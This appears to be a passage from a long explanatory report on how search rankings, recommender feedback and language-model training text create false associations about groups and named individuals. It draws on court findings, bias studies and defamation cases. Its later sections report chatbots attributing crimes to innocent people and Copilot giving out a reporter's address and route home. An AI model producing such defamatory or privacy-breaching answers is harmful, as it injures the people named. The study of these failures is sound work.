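Rankings influence chatbots as well as readers, through grounding. Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a tool that uses RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list of web results. FastSearch is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that its results are lower in quality.

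Users' clicks therefore influence which pages Gemini gets about a person. This is an inference from the opinion's separate findings about FastSearch and RankEmbed. Those findings don't show how much clicks matter compared with the raters, or how often they change the selection of pages.

The shorter list could matter a good deal for Marrowby. Suppose full Google Search ranks her staff profile eighth, below seven fraud stories. A reader can scroll down to the profile, but if the grounding tool passes on only the first five results, the model gets five fraud stories, and only the bylines show that she is the reporter. A Microsoft witness testified that chatbots treat search results as fact, so an unrepresentative set of pages can lead to a bad answer even when each page is accurate.

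The Gemini app also receives parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things, which might help. The database holds five billion entities and 500 billion connections. A connection can record that someone works as a reporter, which a click can't do. According to a Google witness, click and query data play no "particularly meaningful" role in building the Knowledge Graph. But the database protects people only if it has an entry for them and the entry is correct, and a regional court reporter may well not have an entry.

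Summaries at the top of the results page could create another feedback loop. Google's AI Overviews feature retrieves search results and uses a language model to summarise them, with links to supporting pages. According to an internal Google document, a page gets more clicks as one of these links than it would as an ordinary result for the same query. If those clicks are logged as usual, a page chosen for one summary would seem more relevant the next time. The evidence that clicks affect later summaries is incomplete. The plaintiffs showed that Google trains a model behind AI Overviews on "Search data", but they did not establish what kind of data it was or how much it mattered.

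### What Google must share with rivals

Google's click records may soon shape other companies' products too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on 5 December 2025, requires Google to give qualified competitors two kinds of data at marginal cost:

- for each page in its search index, an identifier, the web address, a note of duplicates, when Google first saw the page and last crawled it, a spam score and a marker for device type;
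- the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, at least twice during the term of the judgment.

Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models, but it must supply its ranked search results to competitors. At first, it must do this for up to 40 per cent of a competitor's yearly US queries, and the share declines over five years. A user who leaves Google because of what it shows about her could therefore find the same results in the same order on a competitor's search engine.

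To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to US national security and have a plan to compete in or with Google's markets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) added a requirement to recertify every year and named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would have no difficulty doing so. The judge included chatbot makers because people now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into search engines. The licence allows the data to be used only to serve users through search engines, search adverts and AI products, so academics cannot use it to trace how a false association arose.

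Rivals that learn from these clicks without correcting for position will also learn the effects of Google's layout. The data must first pass through privacy filters, which will affect well-known and little-known people differently. One filter, k-anonymity, releases a record only if it can't be told apart from those of at least a set number of other people. Google's own filters removed 99 per cent of queries from data that it shared under European rules. A similar filter would probably remove most searches for somebody like Marrowby and keep many of those for a politician or film star. Google's rivals could therefore receive rumours that many people search for, but few about private individuals.

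The judgment could still change, because Google has appealed and the government has cross-appealed. In May 2026 the trial judge refused to pause parts of it during the appeal because the compelled sharing was "still months away", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), but he left Google free to ask again. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so the appeal was still undecided at the start of that month.

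### Adverts that ask whether someone was arrested

Adverts can also imply things about people, and they involve an advertiser whose choices are hard to see. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) studied adverts that appeared when someone searched for a person's full name. Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, included the searched name in its adverts. Some were neutral, such as "Looking for Trevon Jones?", and others suggested a criminal past, such as "Trevon Jones, Arrested?"

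Lecture slides from Data Responsibly, a teaching and research project, summarise early examples from Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. Adverts suggesting a criminal record appeared for her own name and for two other women called Latanya, only one of whom had an arrest record attached to her name. None of the company's adverts appeared for three women called Kristen, although two of their names had such a record.

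Six names were too few to prove much, so Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on google.com and reuters.com, which both carried adverts delivered by Google. She chose first names that parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. These names predicted race correctly in 88 per cent of cases for the Black-identifying names and 96 per cent for the white-identifying ones.

In the clearest examples, searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up adverts suggestive of an arrest 81 to 86 per cent of the time on one site and 92 to 95 per cent on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29 per cent of searches on one site and 0 to 60 per cent on the other. Across the sample on the site that carried more adverts, a Black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely to bring up an advert suggestive of an arrest record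 (for example, 60 adverts in every hundred rather than 48). Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, was one exception, drawing such adverts in 81 per cent of searches on one site and in every search on the other.

The adverts appeared regardless of whether the company's database held an arrest record for the name. For a person with no record, the advert's question falsely implied an arrest, much as the suggestion "ines marrowby fraud" implies a connection without stating one.

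The advertiser might have caused the pattern by writing different adverts for different names. Google might also have treated the names differently, by design or because of what users clicked. Sweeney explains that when an advertiser supplies several versions of an advert, Google's system first gives them equal weight, then favours those that attract more clicks. A small difference in users' behaviour could therefore be enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that out of 1,000 people who see each version after searching for a Black-identifying name, 12 click the arrest version and 10 click the neutral one, and that the figures are reversed for white-identifying names. If the system shares out later adverts in proportion to clicks, the arrest version gets 55 per cent of the adverts for Black-identifying names and 45 per cent of those for white-identifying names. If the system always picks the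 version with more clicks, it shows the arrest version in every search for a Black-identifying name and in no search for a white-identifying one.

Sweeney's design could not separate these causes, because she recorded only the adverts that appeared. An advertiser that assigned the arrest version to 55 per cent of Black-identifying names and 45 per cent of white-identifying names would have produced the same results as the system that chose adverts by clicks. To separate the causes, she would have needed the advertiser's instructions and Google's click records. Alternatively, a researcher could buy adverts, give Google the same versions for every name and check whether it began to show them at different rates for the two groups of names.

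Instant Checkmate said it gave Google the same advert text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If that was true, the difference between first names must have arisen after the adverts reached Google, and clicks would be the most likely explanation. But the company had a reason to deny responsibility. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that both companies denied racial profiling and that the cause is hard to identify without more access to Google's advertising system than Google allows. The study is strong evidence that the adverts differed by name in 2013, but it is weak evidence about the cause and can't show what Google's advertising system does now.

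### A false suspect in Southport

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. British law prevented the police and press from naming a suspect of that age. *From rumours to riots* (2024), by the extremism research organisation ISD, traces how a false name spread in the absence of the real one. An X user wrote that the attacker was "Ali al-Shakati", an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before and was on a security service's watch list. A website that called itself a news outlet repeated the name, and larger accounts, including one with 2.8 million followers, then cited the website.

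Merseyside Police said around midday on 30 July that the name was wrong, and told the same to Full Fact, the fact-checking charity that published *Incorrect name for Southport stabbings suspect circulates online*. By 3pm that day, more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the name over 30,000 times. That count would include corrections and questions as well as accusations.

X and TikTok then both showed the name to people who had not necessarily looked for it. X listed it in the "What's happening" panel as a topic trending in the UK. ISD took a screenshot of that panel before the police denial, when nobody had confirmed the name. On TikTok, a search for "Southport" brought up the suggestion "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" under the label "Others searched for". ISD captured that suggestion about nine hours after the police had publicly rejected the name.

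According to TikTok's label, the suggestion came from other people's searches. Some of those people may have searched just after hearing the denial, as in the example of Marrowby's bribe. The screenshots show that the recommendations existed, but not how many users saw them, how long they lasted or whether anyone learned the name from them.

ISD describes the name as fake, so the false association harmed a group more than an individual. The posts linked Muslims and migrants to the murder of children, and the four most widely shared posts containing the name came from accounts that often promoted hostility to those groups. On the evening of 30 July, rioters attacked the local mosque and injured more than 50 police officers. The TikTok screenshot dates from about nine o'clock that evening, so it isn't evidence that the suggestion helped start the riot. A year later, the ISD analysts Manzi and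 Rose (2025), in *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*, wrote that the platforms' slowness in curbing false claims "may have significantly contributed" to the violence. That caution is justified, because far-right networks were also using the platforms to organise, and no one has separated their effect from that of the recommendations.

Real people can face the same kind of accusation. PolitiFact reported that after a shooting at Brown University in December 2025, influencers and other social media users baselessly blamed a Palestinian student there, and that posts with his name and photograph drew hundreds of thousands of views. Police later identified a different man, who was already dead. The view counts don't show whether a recommender brought the posts to people or followers passed them on.

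Part of the feed code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 gives some idea of why such posts do well. The system estimated how likely each user was to like, repost or reply to a post, multiplied each estimate by a weight and added the results to get the post's score. The weight for a reply was 27 times the weight for a like. Amnesty International analysed the code in 2025 and concluded that the system favoured posts that provoke heated exchanges and lacked adequate safeguards against harm. Under these weights, a post would have scored higher for a user who was likely to reply "that isn't his name", and much lower for one who was likely to report it to the moderators. But the weights are from more than a year before Southport, and X may have changed them by then.

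### What recommender studies measure

Most research on recommenders measures unequal exposure, such as popularity bias, and rarely checks whether the recommended material is true of the people it mentions. There is therefore much less direct evidence that recommenders spread false associations than that they concentrate attention, and much of the evidence on false associations comes from single cases such as Southport.

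*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury et al., 2020) used film ratings to simulate users who repeatedly choose from a recommender's list. After each round, the researchers added the simulated choices to the users' records and retrained the recommender. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations, the recommended films became less varied, and the users' recorded tastes became more alike. These effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group.

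This supports the general idea behind the 16-to-1 example, that a recommender can learn from reactions to its own choices and drift away from what users originally preferred. The size of the drift depends on assumptions about how people choose, and real users also find things through friends, searches and the news. The study also did not test whether anything the recommender showed was false.

To test false associations directly, researchers would have to check whether what posts imply about real people is true, then vary where the posts appear to see whether position alone makes the false ones spread. Outsiders can check the posts, but usually only the platform can vary their positions. Researchers have separately studied whether readers come to believe what a ranking implies, using experiments with image search and searches for politicians that didn't need a platform's help.

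## How do language models learn associations about groups from web text?

Recommenders learn about people from what users do with a post, but a language model has only the text during pretraining, so its main signal of popularity is how often people have written something.

At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose the text contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", of which 90 continue with "she" and 10 with "he". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 1 bit. Giving "she" 0.9 and "he" 0.1 produces the lowest possible average, about 0.47 bits, so training pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text.

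The model then applies the same 0.9 probability to a nurse nobody has written about. If the system picks words at random according to their probabilities, about nine in ten nurses in its stories will be women, but if it always picks the most probable word, all of them will be. A system can therefore exaggerate a pattern even when the model has learned the frequencies perfectly.

The frequencies also reflect the world unevenly. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations, in samples from Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, led by "homemaker" at 85 per cent. Women's share of most occupations was lower in the text than in US employment statistics.

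### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts of joint mentions can mislead, because a common word turns up near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the joint mentions with the number that chance would produce:

PMI = log₂ (joint mentions found ÷ joint mentions expected by chance)

Imagine a collection of a million sentences, in which 10,000 name a certain group and 20,000 contain the word "violence". If the two were unrelated, "violence" would appear in 2 per cent of the group's sentences, the same share as in the whole collection, which is 200 sentences. If it actually appears in 800, the pair occurs four times as often as chance predicts. Its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is then 2 bits, since each bit stands for a doubling. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less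 often.

Three very different collections of text could produce this result:

| What the sentences describe | Collection A | Collection B | Collection C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on members of the group | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks by members of the group | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| News and debate about whether the group is violent | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| PMI | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

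In collection A, the group is mostly the victim of the violence, and in collection C, many of the sentences that mention violence may be denials. In all three collections, 92 per cent of the sentences about the group don't mention violence.

A language model trains on whole sentences, so in principle it can learn who attacked whom. But if it learns mainly that two words go together, as in the Copperton experiment, text from a campaign against attacks on a minority could strengthen the model's association between that minority and violence.

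PMI also depends on how close two words must be to count as a joint mention. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) used a window of five tokens (words or parts of words) to look for stereotyped pairs in a test dataset. In *Cross-Care* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues used windows of 50 to 250 tokens to match diseases with demographic groups. Wider windows catch more real connections, but also more words that appear near each other by chance.

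### From word embeddings to GPT-3

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words around it. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the list for "man" from the list for "computer programmer", added the list for "woman", and got a result close to the list for "homemaker". In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced a more systematic test. It measures, for example, whether men's names are closer than women's names to words about careers, and women's names closer to words about family. They found that embeddings reproduced biases that psychologists had already measured in people.

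Closeness between lists of numbers is only indirect evidence of what a system will write. Thaler and colleagues note that such measures may correlate poorly with a model's behaviour in actual tasks. Later studies have mostly examined generated text or the probabilities of whole sentences.

In a 2021 study, Abubakar Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, the opening "Two Muslims walked into a". *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) summarises the results: about 66 per cent of the completions were violent, far more than for any other religious group tested. When asked for analogies, GPT-3 matched Muslims with terrorists in 23 per cent of cases.

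It is harder to say how much has changed. *MIRAGE* sets out to repeat the completion test on six later models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but labels the rates in its results table "illustrative placeholders", so they can't serve as evidence. Tests with pairs of sentences give usable figures for some newer models. One of them, StereoSet, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to a version that reverses the stereotype. A model with no preference would favour the stereotyped version in 50 per cent of pairs. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 61 and 63 per cent for five small research models from 2025 that had only been pretrained. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-3's 66 per cent, and a chatbot's answers also depend on later training, refusals and safety instructions.

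### How votes and filters choose the text

Popularity affects which text a model learns from, because developers select only part of the web for training. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). It treated the votes as a sign that other people had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, so an amusing rumour could meet this threshold as easily as a good encyclopaedia article.

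The people who vote also differ from the general public. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, cite research suggesting that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. They suggest that this might contribute to how models represent women, but they did not test it.

Companies disclose little about how they select text now. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), which compared GPT-4's output with associations between diseases and demographic groups in commonly used datasets, notes that the original training data is rarely public. Open research projects disclose more. Many use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text, and discard pages with low scores. The classifier for DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, was trained partly on highly rated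 posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Reddit votes therefore still affect which pages are kept, including pages that nobody has linked to on Reddit.

To see how the choice of training text affects stereotypes, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in that text. Each had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Removing Reddit from one version of Dolma brought the scores for gender stereotypes closer to 50 per cent on both StereoSet and a similar test called CrowS-Pairs. The scores for race rose on one test and fell on the other. Keeping only the pages that the DCLM classifier ranked in the top tenth raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points for one collection of web text and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

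Some of these differences may be due to chance. The same study examined ten smaller models that had identical training text and differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values, among other things. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores still varied by 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. So a change of 3.7 points after filtering is no larger than the differences chance can produce, at least in smaller models. Votes have clearly helped to choose training text, but there is little evidence that this makes models more or less prone to stereotypes than other ways of choosing it.

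### Testing models for stereotypes from autocomplete

Searches and web pages are separate records of what people write, so one can check whether the same stereotypes appear in both. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* did this using about 2,000 stereotypes collected from autocomplete. The researchers gave language models sentences such as "Why are Asian parents so", followed by a blank, and took the 200 most probable words for the blank. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, BART and two related multilingual models. They date from 2018 to 2020 and learned by restoring hidden or damaged text rather than by predicting the next word.

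Words such as "good" and "bad" fit almost any group, so a probable word isn't necessarily a stereotype. The researchers therefore divided each word's probability after the group's name by its probability when the name was also hidden, and took the logarithm. If "strict" has a probability of 4 per cent after "Asian parents" and 1 per cent after an unnamed group, the ratio is 4. The measure works like PMI, but uses the model's probabilities instead of counts. For "Why are old people so bad with", the most probable words were "memory", "math", "money" and "children" before the correction, and "memory", "alcohol", "technology" and "dates" after it.

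The team then checked how many of the autocomplete stereotypes appeared near the top of each model's list. All the models reproduced some of them, to broadly similar extents, and for most models the overlap was highest for stereotypes about countries. BERT was trained only on books and English Wikipedia, so its matches can't come from search logs. They suggest that people put the same stereotypes into searches and published text. As in the autocomplete audits, the question invites a stereotype, so the test doesn't show whether the models would produce one unprompted.

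The researchers also looked up the predicted words in a dictionary of emotions, which gave them an emotional profile of each group to compare across models. For gay people, the smaller version of RoBERTa predicted words such as "filthy" and "gross", which the dictionary links to disgust. The profiles from the smaller versions of RoBERTa and BART, which have different designs but were trained on the same text, correlated at 0.44. Profiles from the small and large versions of the same model showed little or no correlation, even though these were also trained on the same text. The training text alone evidently doesn't determine which associations a model learns.

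In another experiment, the team trained the smaller versions further on news from five outlets read in the US (the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart). They trained each model separately on each outlet, in a single pass through 4,354 articles. Associations shifted within about 1,000 articles. After training on the New Yorker, RoBERTa's words for police officers came to include "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly". After training on Fox News, they included "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional". BERT began to link Black women with "violent" after training on either Fox News or Breitbart, but not the other outlets.

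Training on articles from Reuters or The New Yorker made the models reproduce fewer of the autocomplete stereotypes, while the other three outlets made little difference. The researchers speculate that models pick up fewer stereotypes from large amounts of more nuanced text, but they warn that they picked out only a few interesting examples, too few to support firm conclusions about the outlets.

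For example, language models learned "racist" as a typical word for white Americans when trained on the Guardian or on Breitbart, but not on any other outlet. The Guardian is on the left and Breitbart on the far right, so their writers probably used the word in very different arguments. One may have reported racism while the other complained about accusations of it, as in the collections of sentences with the same PMI.

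### Cross-Care and who gets which disease

To check whether models follow their training text, researchers need that text to be public. Chen and colleagues used the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile, an open 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then gave the models sentences such as "Arthritis patients are usually Hispanic in America", in ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease by the scores the models gave the sentences. For 15 of the diseases, official US surveys also provided a ranking by how common the disease really is in each group.

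The team compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two rankings put each pair of groups in the same order. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The rankings usually correlated more strongly with the counts in the Pile, especially for gender, as one would expect if models learn about diseases from what people write and not from medical surveys. But they didn't follow the counts closely either. The introduction to *Cross-Care* states that the models' output lines up with differences in the training text, while its results describe the match for the top racial group as "generally poor". For 86 of the 89 diseases, the counts placed Indigenous people second from last, whereas the models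 nearly always put Hispanic people there. On gender, larger models followed the text less closely than small ones.

Part of the mismatch may come from the counts. White people ranked first for 87 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, but these were raw counts, which tend to be higher for groups that writers mention more often. Suppose a dataset mentions white people 100,000 times, including 1,000 times near "diabetes", and Indigenous people 5,000 times, including 200 times near "diabetes". White people rank first on raw counts, although diabetes appears near 1 per cent of their mentions and 4 per cent of the mentions of Indigenous people. PMI would reverse the order. The program also couldn't distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". *Cross-Care* therefore provides stronger evidence that models are wrong about who gets ill than about how they came to be wrong.

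The researchers then tried better-known models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, in four languages. None had a tau above 0.35 against real prevalence, and the median was −0.05. The answers also changed with the language of the question. The Llama 2 models tended to favour Black people as the typical patients in English and Spanish, and white people in Chinese and French. Real prevalence doesn't depend on the language of the question, so the difference must come from the models. The team suspects the mix of languages in pretraining but has no firm explanation.

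### Women's ages in pictures, text and CVs

Many stereotypes, such as the idea that a group's parents are strict, are hard to check because nobody can measure the trait. Stereotypes about age are easier to check. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The association between working women and youth is therefore false of the group as a whole, even though many working women are young.

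The team found this association across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The ages came from human coders, software or public records, depending on the dataset. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the women shown were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 5.4 years younger in Google Images. The gap was largest in occupations with higher status and pay.

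Researchers measured how strongly GPT-2 Large associated each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with men or women and with older or younger people. The two measures had a correlation of 0.87, so the categories the model linked to men were very often those it linked to older people. Eight other language models showed the same tendency.

ChatGPT showed the same pattern when it wrote CVs. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. Most were for applicants with one of 32 names, half male and half female, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Within the same occupations, the women in the CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

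The team then asked the model to score the CVs out of 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, and each extra year of age raised the score by about 0.04 points more with a man's name than with a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Such a difference matters mainly when an employer ranks many similar applicants by score. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men.

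The experiment on people used Google Images instead of ChatGPT, and 459 people from a nationally representative US sample completed it. Each participant estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. One group searched for and uploaded a picture of someone in the occupation before estimating the age. A control group uploaded pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before giving its estimates.

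For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. This figure overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose the pictures themselves, and someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have picked a young woman. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man. In the control group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female already guessed 2.15 years younger than those who thought it was mostly male. The image searches widened that gap by 0.84 years, so they seem to have strengthened a belief that many participants already held.

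OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4o mini was trained on, so ChatGPT's CVs can't be traced to particular text. The web is a likely source because the same tendency appears in web images, older models and a chatbot, but later training could also have added to it.

### Does the text cause the association?

Yahia and colleagues tested open models with sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "diligent" in the training text from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". They checked whether the model favoured the stereotyped sentence more strongly when this difference was larger, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

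In two families of models, the preference for a stereotype correlated with how often the group and the trait appeared near each other in the training text. The correlation was absent before training and reliable by step 2,000, while the model was still learning to predict ordinary text. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotype scores rose fastest in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and changed little afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that models learn stereotypes the same way they learn grammar and facts. But something else about the text could have produced the preference. Writers who often put "Italy" near "lazy" may also tell stories about lazy Italians without using the word "lazy", and the model could learn the stereotype from those stories.

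In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from saved early versions of OLMo 2, with one billion and seven billion parameters. They repeated a short stretch of pretraining, changing only the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession. They replaced "he" with "she" for professions dominated by men, and "she" with "he" for those dominated by women.

The researchers gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person "she" referred to. Models trained on the original text did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype. Retraining on the altered text narrowed this gap for both model sizes and both kinds of profession. The rest of the training was the same, apart from small variations between runs, which the researchers measured by repeating the runs. This is good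 evidence that the way the text pairs pronouns with professions causes part of the bias.

The same study shows that joint mentions are only part of the cause of what a model learns. For simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, the team replaced every document in the batch in which both names appeared. The models became worse at facts they would otherwise have just learned, but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was between 17 and 44 per cent of the documents. Models can apparently build a connection from earlier text, or from chains of documents in which the two names never appear together. Removing the sentences that link a group to violence would therefore probably weaken the association without erasing it.

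Models' output also differs from their training text in ways that are harder to interpret. Thaler and colleagues generated more than three million texts about occupations and found that OLMo's base model, which had only been through pretraining, mentioned women even less often than its training text did. Some of this difference may come from how they counted, because they discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words but did not do the same for the training data. A story with five men and one woman would add to the female count in the training data but would be discarded if the model generated it.

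Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports a much larger departure from the training text in ClinicalBERT, a model with extra training on notes from a US hospital. The word "refused" appeared about twice as often in the notes on Black patients as in those on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Of 32 statistically significant differences between groups, 21 went in the opposite direction to those in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of the bias.

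At least some of it has a simpler explanation. Soetan took patients' race from the hospital's admission records, while the model had only the text of the notes. If a note never mentions that a patient is Black, the model can't learn from it to connect "refused" with the word "Black". ClinicalBERT also started as an ordinary BERT model, so it may have kept associations it learned from books and Wikipedia. The paper reports 17 significant results in one place and 32 in another, which is a further reason for caution.

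Still, several studies find that a model's associations are hard to predict from the text it was trained on. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a healthcare dataset with models trained on general web text by asking both about opioid prescriptions. Patients' demographic details affected all the models' answers, but in different and often unpredictable ways. Unlike the web-trained models, the healthcare models overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for elderly patients.

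### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better. This training changes how often a chatbot mentions a group more than it changes what the chatbot associates with that group. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had models write about people in various occupations, using prompts that didn't state gender. Later training made the models write about women more often across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

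Later training can make the overall numbers of men and women more balanced while leaving stereotypes about jobs in place. Suppose a base model makes 10 per cent of its mechanics and 70 per cent of its nurses women, and later training raises these figures to 30 and 95 per cent. Women now appear more often in both jobs, but a nurse is still far more likely than a mechanic to be a woman, and the gap has grown from 60 points to 65. Thaler and colleagues also found less imbalance after later training, with the stereotypes still in place. Their comparison isn't exact, because they gave the base model unfinished statements and the trained versions questions.

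Chen and colleagues found that later training didn't bring the largest Llama 2 model's associations between diseases and groups closer to real prevalence. In English, every version with later training leaned more towards women and less towards Black people as typical patients than the base model did. These changes mostly appeared in the language of the later training examples.

Yahia and colleagues disrupted how three small models processed a group's name in a sentence, which weakened the models' preference for the stereotype. They then restored parts of the internal activity one at a time to see which brought the preference back. The same parts mattered in the base models and in the versions trained further. Activity copied from a base model into its trained version restored the preference about as well as the trained version's own activity, and the reverse was also true. The strength of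 the preferences changed with further training, but not consistently. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

These three models had between 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, which also go through much more training after the initial training on web text. In models of this size, that later training appears to leave the associations from web text largely in place and to change how readily they appear in the output.

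## Why do AI systems attribute other people's crimes to named individuals?

Stereotypes are about groups, but a chatbot can also attribute someone else's crime to a named person. The invented reporter Ines Marrowby has a real counterpart, Martin Bernklau, who covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades.

### Three people and three errors

In 2024 Bernklau typed his name and "Tübingen" into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check how his articles were doing online. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions came from defendants in cases he had reported on. One answer was about a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had confessed in court to abusing children. Another, which he read aloud in a video on the platform alugha,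 was about a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. Because the ages differ, Copilot had probably attached his name to several defendants.

Copilot also gave out Bernklau's address and phone number and, on request, a route to his home. It had apparently identified him correctly but mistaken his role. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then came back. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Microsoft later set up a fixed reply explaining that he was not guilty.

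James Keene is an American author who pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court convicted Hall, Keene had his conviction expunged, and Keene's memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. According to a judge's summary of Keene's claims, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" in May and June 2025 got AI Overviews with false statements about him. One described him as sentenced to life without parole for murdering three women, and another placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. These details fit Hall much better than Keene, so Hall's story is the likely source.

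Keene also says that each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements, and that Google apologised all three times he complained. In October 2026 he added newer examples to his lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the Butner claim had reappeared in June 2026, and that a September Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The kingpin claim exaggerates his own record and includes nothing about Hall.

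Microsoft's search engine Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, in a summary reproduced in *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The summary introduced the educator as the Aerospace Professor and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each half was accurate about one of the two men. This is entity conflation, whereas Copilot confused Bernklau's role with the defendants', and the Overviews apparently confused two people in the same story.

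Journalists documented Copilot's answers about Bernklau, and Microsoft responded. Keene's account is still an allegation, because the judge who let part of his case proceed had to assume the facts he alleged were true. Battle sued in 2023, but the court sent the dispute to arbitration, so there has been no public finding about how Bing produced its summary.

Nobody has published an inspection of any of these systems, so every explanation is an inference. The usual one is co-occurrence. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab article, argues that the most probable words to follow Bernklau's name relate to the crimes he covered. Thorne says the articles "must presumably" have been in the training data. Bernklau has a similar theory, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. But Copilot also cites web pages. In one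 answer about Bernklau, it linked to videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem, and only one link led to a video of his. The error could have started in pretraining, in the retrieved pages or in both.

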